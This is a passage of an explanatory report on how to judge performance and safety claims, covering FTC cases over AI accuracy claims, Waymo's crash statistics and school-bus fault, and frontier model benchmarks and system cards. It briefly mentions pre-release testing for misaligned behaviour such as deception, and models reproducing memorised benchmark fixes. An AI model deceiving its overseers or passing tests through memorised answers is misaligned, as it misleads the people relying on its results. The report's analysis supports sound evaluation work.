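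The scanners could easily have found no guns because nobody carried one past them, so the result does not necessarily mean that they failed. New York's transit agency, the MTA (2024), reported that police had seized 19 illegal guns in the entire system in the first 12 weeks of that year. Seizures undercount the guns that people carry, but if the true rate is anywhere near that low, the most likely number of guns among 2,749 riders is zero.

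A gun could also have gone through without setting off an alarm, and the published figures would not show it. Someone carrying a gun could have refused the search and walked away, and police did not disclose how many riders refused. The pilot therefore gives no estimate of the scanner's sensitivity to guns. To estimate it, testers would have to carry guns through the scanner. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 passes without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1% of guns.

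The four-sentence police statement also left out how long each screening took and how many officers it required. Those details would have helped test Evolv's claims about speed and labour costs, which probably matter to a transit system as much as detection does.

### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision makes face recognition software that lets people open their home security panels. Between 2018 and 2024 it advertised "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces, and "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market", according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim, and used NIST's public test data to make its case. Regulators can use such data to check a seller's claims without running their own tests.

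The FTC also alleged that the training claim was wrong. IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. Even if the figure of millions had been true, it would have been poor support for a claim of no bias. A large training set may help a model treat groups equally, but only a test of the finished model can show whether it does.

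Hardly any test could support a claim of zero bias. If a tester compares 1,000 pairs of different people from each of two groups and finds no false matches, the true false match rate could still be as high as 0.3% in one group and a hundredth of that in the other. A seller could honestly report the size of its test and say that it found no difference between the groups tested. The Home Office's description of its new face matching algorithm as "without bias" is similarly hard to support with a test.

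The settlement, which the FTC finalised in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The FTC had also alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit.

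To support such a low rate, the company would need about 300,000 independently checked notes with no severe errors found, by the rule of three. One severe error would raise the number to about 474,000, and two would raise it to about 630,000. At five minutes a note, checking 300,000 notes would take one person 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Checkers also miss errors. If they caught only half of the severe ones, they would have to check 600,000 notes without finding any.

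Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but it would have needed enough trained people to compare them with patients' records. An audit of 3,000 notes is more realistic, but if it found no severe errors, it would support only an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the severe error rate, a hundred times the advertised figure.

The figure also needs a unit. If the company counted individual statements, and a typical note contained 20, a rate of 1 in 100,000 statements would allow one severe error per 5,000 notes. A hospital would also need to know which errors counted as severe, since sellers' definitions of hallucination can differ as widely as those of the legal research vendors.

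The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced in 2024 that an investigation had found Pieces' metrics "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the company's product. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release.

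An outsider cannot settle that dispute without knowing how many notes the company checked and how it checked them. But if the FTC's standard applied, the burden would be on Pieces to produce evidence for the figure.

The agreement carries no financial penalty and runs for five years. It requires Pieces to explain its performance claims more clearly and to tell customers how to use its products and how the products could cause harm. These disclosures may be more useful to a hospital than the record-keeping in Workado's order, because staff who know what the company counted as a severe error can at least ask how many notes the figure is based on.

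### The direction of enforcement

The FTC's campaign against misleading AI claims has continued under a new administration. In autumn 2024, under President Biden, the agency announced five cases as Operation AI Comply, and its five commissioners voted unanimously to act against Evolv that November. In April 2025, under President Trump and with Ferguson as chairman, the commission approved the Workado settlement by three votes to none. The head of its consumer protection bureau said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for "legitimate providers" to reach customers, a reason that suits a pro-business agency.

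In December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, one of the companies in Operation AI Comply, after the Trump administration told it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews, and the FTC had objected that people could use it to produce fake ones. The case did not depend on a claim about accuracy, so setting the order aside does not by itself weaken the rule that sellers need evidence for their figures.

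The penalties for breaking that rule the first time are light. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the section of the FTC Act later used against Evolv allows only orders about present and future conduct, not refunds for past sales. Ferguson thought even letting schools out of their contracts put the FTC "on the very edge of its authority", and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from that part of the order. A company can therefore advertise an unsupported figure for years, as IntelliVision allegedly did, and settle by agreeing to stop.

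Each breach of a final order such as Workado's can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC. Workado's first compliance report was due in August 2026. The order does not require anyone to publish the report, so customers may never learn whether the company has tested its detector on marketing copy.

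## Waymo's crash record as evidence of safety

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes how often they crash compared with human drivers. Serious crashes, like the severe errors that Pieces counted in hospital notes, are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very large number of trials. Waymo has enough, because its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company also publishes data that let outsiders check its percentages.

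Waymo's crash data are strong evidence that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the same streets. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, and they leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. For example, in 2025 and 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

### Why test driving cannot settle the question

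In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US policy institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was as safe as human drivers. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation is the one behind the rule of three, with each mile as an independent trial. At the human rate, a fleet's chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

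n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When this estimate was made, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

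That distance is the minimum, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Testers would need to observe 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show a rate as low as the human one.

Short tests can still expose a bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only six of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A few thousand miles are enough to reject such a system. As cars improve, crashes become rarer and measuring their rate takes more miles,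 until only a fleet already carrying passengers can drive enough of them.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo's Safety Impact hub, a public website, counts only the miles its cars drive without a human driver. The comparison covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It groups crashes by outcome: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records do not count such vehicles either.

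The human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the same types of road. Waymo counts crashed vehicles in this benchmark rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a single fleet's crash rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

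Waymo then weights the benchmark by where its cars go. If a third of its miles in a city were downtown, the downtown human crash rate would get a third of the weight. This matters because busy districts generally have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Waymo next raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the current benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower than the human rate, compared with 82% lower with the correction. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

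Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by treating crashes as random events with a constant average rate. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small crash counts, because human drivers in the same places cover billions of miles.

### What the figures show

Waymo's researchers published the method and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle, such as a car hitting a pole, were also significantly less frequent.

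The hub's figures to June 2026 cover almost five times that distance. The first three pairs of counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
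| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed 95% less often than those in human-driven cars.

Chance is unlikely to explain even the result for serious crashes, which rests on just three events. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. However, the count of three could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get a report in time for publication.

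Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They do worst in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but in many of them another driver probably ran into the back of the Waymo. An independent study found that driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

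### Deaths

Waymo's mileage is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not yet support a conclusion about deaths. Their figure applies to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was plainly not to blame, but if deaths are counted for human drivers regardless of fault, they have to be counted the same way for Waymo.

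With one death in 271.3 million miles, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate of 1.09 for human drivers. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo says on the hub that it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

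Waymo's publicity is easier to misread. In a June 2026 post, Waymo (2026) said its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes "causing serious or fatal injuries". Counting serious and fatal injuries together is good practice, because a system that caused only deaths would look perfect on a count of serious injuries alone. But a reader could easily take the 94% as a finding about deaths, when nearly all the expected crashes in that group are nonfatal. It is reasonable to expect cars with so few serious crashes to kill fewer people too, but the record does not yet show this.

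### Checks by outsiders

Waymo wrote the studies itself, and peer reviewers can check a study's method but seldom recheck its data. In response to this objection, Waymo says anyone can download the mileage, the list of crashes and the benchmarks. NHTSA can investigate a company that fails to report crashes, but the mileage comes only from Waymo.

The best check so far on Waymo's crash record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers started with 736 public-road crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would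 have had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The two sources agree less well on San Francisco and Austin. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, while Waymo's hub reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, although on a small sample, while the hub reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The sources count different outcomes over different periods, so both may be right. But Waymo's San Francisco figure also depends heavily on its benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar. With the Los Angeles benchmark, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would still be large, but it would be 73% instead of 90%.

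Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, although this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

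### Which drivers, roads and software

A benchmark of all local drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for judging what its service changes, because these are the drivers now on the road. That is fair for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but a sober person choosing between a Waymo and driving a new car needs a stricter comparison. Swiss Re's study accounts for the age of the car but not for the driver's sobriety. In it, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars.

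Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but by then Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles for its pilot there. Waymo says no public data now allow a comparison with professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

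Waymo's taxis also travel empty some of the time, so fewer people are in them to be injured. Waymo replies that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is on board, have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain the drop in injury crashes.

Roads and weather limit the claim more. The cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) noted, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. Matching the human benchmark to the same streets makes the comparison fair there, but the result doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Chicago blizzard. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

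The software has changed throughout the count as well. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the mileage argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Its published figures do allow a rough comparison over time. The first 71.1 million miles included 34 airbag crashes, or 0.48 per million miles. The next 200 million included about 46, or 0.23 per million. The cities and streets changed too, but there is no sign that good early results are hiding a later decline in safety.

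A crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles could hide a bad software release. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so a version in use for two months would drive about 17 million. Even if that version tripled Waymo's usual rate of serious crashes, the expected number over those miles would be less than one.

### The school buses

One such release, dated 20 August 2025, introduced a dangerous fault. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car that had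 stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected what later proved to be the first case. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a car driving around a stopped bus. The regulator inferred from the fleet's mileage that other incidents were likely. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

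The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, at least five of them after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the day, and said the company refused. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. When announcing the recall, Waymo said it was proud of its safety record and cited its low rate of injury crashes.

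Waymo's crash record was accurate but had almost no bearing on the school bus fault. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed, so Waymo's table does not count the incident. The useful figure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally, but Waymo does not include it on its safety hub.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport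 accidents. But unlike one driver's mistake, a software fault can recur in thousands of cars whenever they meet the same situation.

The case also shows why fixing the software may not have been enough. The car had correctly stopped, but the person there to help it gave the wrong answer. A test of the software alone would have missed this error, just as the laboratory test of police face matching left out the officers who review the matches.

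By late January the Austin district had counted 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo said it had received no citations involving school buses since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

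Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but the rate per mile could still have fallen a long way. The fleet drove about 17 million miles with the faulty release and more than 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because the public version of NHTSA's filing omits the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Whatever the rate, Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the software recall that was meant to stop it.

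### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo cannot wait for 275 million miles of driving before it releases each new version, so it relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides an overall claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence. For example, the claim that a car is safe around school buses could rest on the claims that it recognises the flashing lights and that it stays still until they stop flashing. Simulations and track tests, with pass marks set beforehand, could support both.

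Waymo claims that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The company says it assesses every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how Waymo operates it. The crash record is then a check on whether this process has worked. In one study that did not depend on mileage, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

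This is a sensible way to test for known dangers, and probably the only practical one, but somebody has to think of the danger first. Concern about holding up a school bus seldom leads human drivers to pass it, so records of human crashes would probably not include such a case. Waymo's process did not stop the August 2025 release, and the company validated the November fix before installing it. The crash record suggests that the process works well on average, but passengers and school districts cannot see the evidence behind a particular release.

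### Tesla's averages and Cruise's omission

Tesla gives the public a much cruder comparison. Its Vehicle Safety Report for the third quarter of 2024 claimed one crash per 7.08 million miles for drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and one per about 670,000 miles for the average US driver. Autopilot needs a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the first figure measures the driver and the system together. Drivers have also used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure includes milder ones.

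In the same report, Teslas without Autopilot went 1.29 million miles per crash, nearly twice the national average, so at least part of the tenfold gap between Autopilot and that average must come from the cars, the drivers, the roads or how crashes were counted. Waymo adjusts for location, road type and reporting to remove such differences, but the 2024 Tesla report made none of these adjustments.

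Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, did not mention in its first written reports to NHTSA that its car had dragged a woman, which is worse than choosing a flattering benchmark. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit the woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

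California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing permission to operate cost it far more.

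A crash table would have recorded the event as one serious injury whether or not Cruise mentioned the dragging. But the dragging showed that the car had not recognized that a person was beneath it, a fault that could happen again. Regulators therefore need honest descriptions of crashes as well as counts.

### What US regulators require

Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, including any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. The most serious reports are due within five days. Waymo filed one five days after its car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A 2025 amendment exempted many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Since 2014 California has had its own reporting rule for companies testing on public roads. Separately, a manufacturer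 that finds a safety defect must file a recall report, and the public learned the cause of the school-bus fault from one of these reports.

The crash order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report under it that a car illegally passed a bus without hitting anyone. Companies also don't have to disclose how many miles their cars drive, or whether a human driver was on board. According to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

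## Benchmark scores and reports from developers of frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a table of benchmark scores with each release, and usually a long report on safety tests. Unlike Waymo's cars, which do one job and have a safety record that a crash rate can largely sum up, a frontier model may do tasks as different as writing code and reading contracts, so no single rate describes how well it works.

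Developers of frontier models run many of these tests themselves. A business customer has to work out how well the model would do the customer's own work, which may be nothing like the benchmarks. Some of the scores also depend heavily on choices that the table of scores leaves out.

### What a customer receives at release

Developers publish their best scores in launch announcements. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. Benchmarks with scores this close to the maximum can't show much improvement in the next model.

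Developers report their capability and safety tests at greater length in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has a different level of safeguards. A customer therefore has to check which configuration produced a score, since it may not be the one on sale to everybody.

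The safeguards can also change which model answers a query. Anthropic explains on the product page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that it automatically routes many flagged queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. This would rarely affect a company that writes marketing copy, but a drug company that chose Fable for its scientific reasoning could get some of its answers from a weaker model unless it joined Anthropic's verification programme.

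Anthropic writes the card and chooses the tests, with some outside help. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5, released in June, credits the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, with contributing to one evaluation. Anthropic added the credit two days after release, along with several corrections. Some charts had "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The card had also given the wrong effort level (the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers) for Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 did best at "high" effort, not "max". Anthropic deserves credit for listing the mistakes, but a customer who had read only the first version might have paid for extra reasoning that made the results worse.

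Some safety conclusions are based on tests of a related model. In June Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. The company expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because it has the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, relies in turn on the company's judgement that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and on the findings that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. This approach sensibly concentrates effort on the most capable model, but a mistake about Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

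A customer can infer from a card that Anthropic looked for particular dangers before release, and roughly how the new model compares with the old one on the same tests, but not how often the model will misread an invoice. The launch post for Fable 5 gives more evidence of how the model performs in use, because it includes feedback from early customers who ran their own tests, but Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

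### One model, two scores

The same model can get very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

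The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

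| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting greatly affects the model's results with the standard harness, but hardly affects them with OpenAI's features. Oddly, with the standard harness, the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The 99.9% in the launch post is the best of six results, though the other five are nearly as high.

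GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic's model is ahead of OpenAI's on the standard setup, but comparing OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 79% would suggest the opposite. A fair comparison would test every model with its own developer's features or test them all without such features.

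The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the higher score as close to misleading, and adds that OpenAI revised five other published metrics after the launch. I think the article judges the 99.9% too harshly. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a better distinction in an earlier dispute, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer, but not a harness made to beat the benchmark.

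By that standard, the right score depends on the customer. The higher score is the relevant one for a company that builds on OpenAI's interface with these features turned on. The lower score is a closer match for a company whose own software drops the hidden reasoning between requests, though the company would not know this from the launch post's headline. Both scores are weak evidence of how the model would perform on work without the fixed rules and definite goal that all of the games have. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that the model has general intelligence.

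### The best of 27 variants

Unlike OpenAI's two scores, the one Meta advertised when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 came from a model that customers could not use. The score was a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public leaderboard, which put the model in second place. Visitors to the site see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", tuned for conversation, that it did not release. LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and it tightened its rules. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena rated it.

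Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that selective entry went well beyond one model. Some developers privately tested several unreleased variants on the site and published only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

Luck alone gives such a developer a small advantage. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will then be about 20 points too high on average. A lead of d points corresponds to winning a share of votes equal to

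1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so 20 points means winning about 53% of the time instead of 50%. Fresh votes after release would remove this kind of luck. They would not remove the larger advantage, which is that a developer with 27 attempts can learn what voters like. That might be a friendlier tone or a longer answer, neither of which helps a company that wants its accounts reconciled.

The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received about 30%. Having more of this data makes it easier for a developer to train a model to do well in the arena in particular.

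LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that a developer who submits fewer variants than a rival has not been treated unfairly, since anyone may submit more. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, so they also had an interest in the dispute. LMArena's reply addresses the complaint about unequal rules fairly well, but a buyer who sees one rating still cannot tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

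### SWE-bench Verified

Developers have also advertised coding models with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose answers were already public. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a real bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have already dealt with. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The grader then runs tests that the model was not given. Tests that failed before the real fix must now pass, to check that the change solves the problem, and tests that passed before must still pass, to check that it has not broken something else. The score is the share of tasks on which the model's change passes all of these tests.

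OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying programmers to remove faulty tasks from an older version. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and at least 59% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that was not in the task description.

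That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote good code but could not guess what those tests required could score no higher than about 84%, and the best models had already reached about 81%.

A model can get past that ceiling if its training text included the answer. The projects and their fixes are on the public internet, so they end up in training text and contaminate the benchmark. OpenAI found that leading models from three companies, itself included, could reproduce details of the original fix for some tasks. One task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, needs a parameter called "edit_only" that the report does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced the parameter in version 4.1. The two faults reinforce each other here, because a model that has memorised the fix can pass an unfair test that a good programmer would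 fail.

Even when a model passes a benchmark's tests without cheating, its code may be less usable than a buyer assumes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half, after adjusting for the fact that they also reject some human-written fixes. If the same held for a model that passed 80% of the tasks, a project would accept only about 40% of its changes without revision.

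The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because a human programmer whose change is rejected can read the comments and try again, while the models could not. The models tested were also from 2024 and 2025. But the finding is directly useful to a company that merges AI-written code because it passes tests, since the company is relying on the same signal as the benchmark.

This is a failure of construct validity, because the benchmark measures whether code passes certain tests, while buyers read the score as a measure of software engineering. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences and found similar gaps across the field. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests to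 compare models.

Many of those 445 benchmarks never appear in a launch announcement, so the review's findings may not apply to the ones that do. But missing statistics matter in launch announcements too. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and developers have advertised smaller leads than that.

### Right once, or right every time

Most scores that developers publish when they launch a model give the share of questions it gets right on a single try. That is a poor guide for a business that sends the same kind of request thousands of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants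 with, for example, the names changed or the objects rearranged.

Each model answered every question six times. The strict score for a family is the probability that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four on each of the four questions. If it answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, on this measure. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score.

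| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
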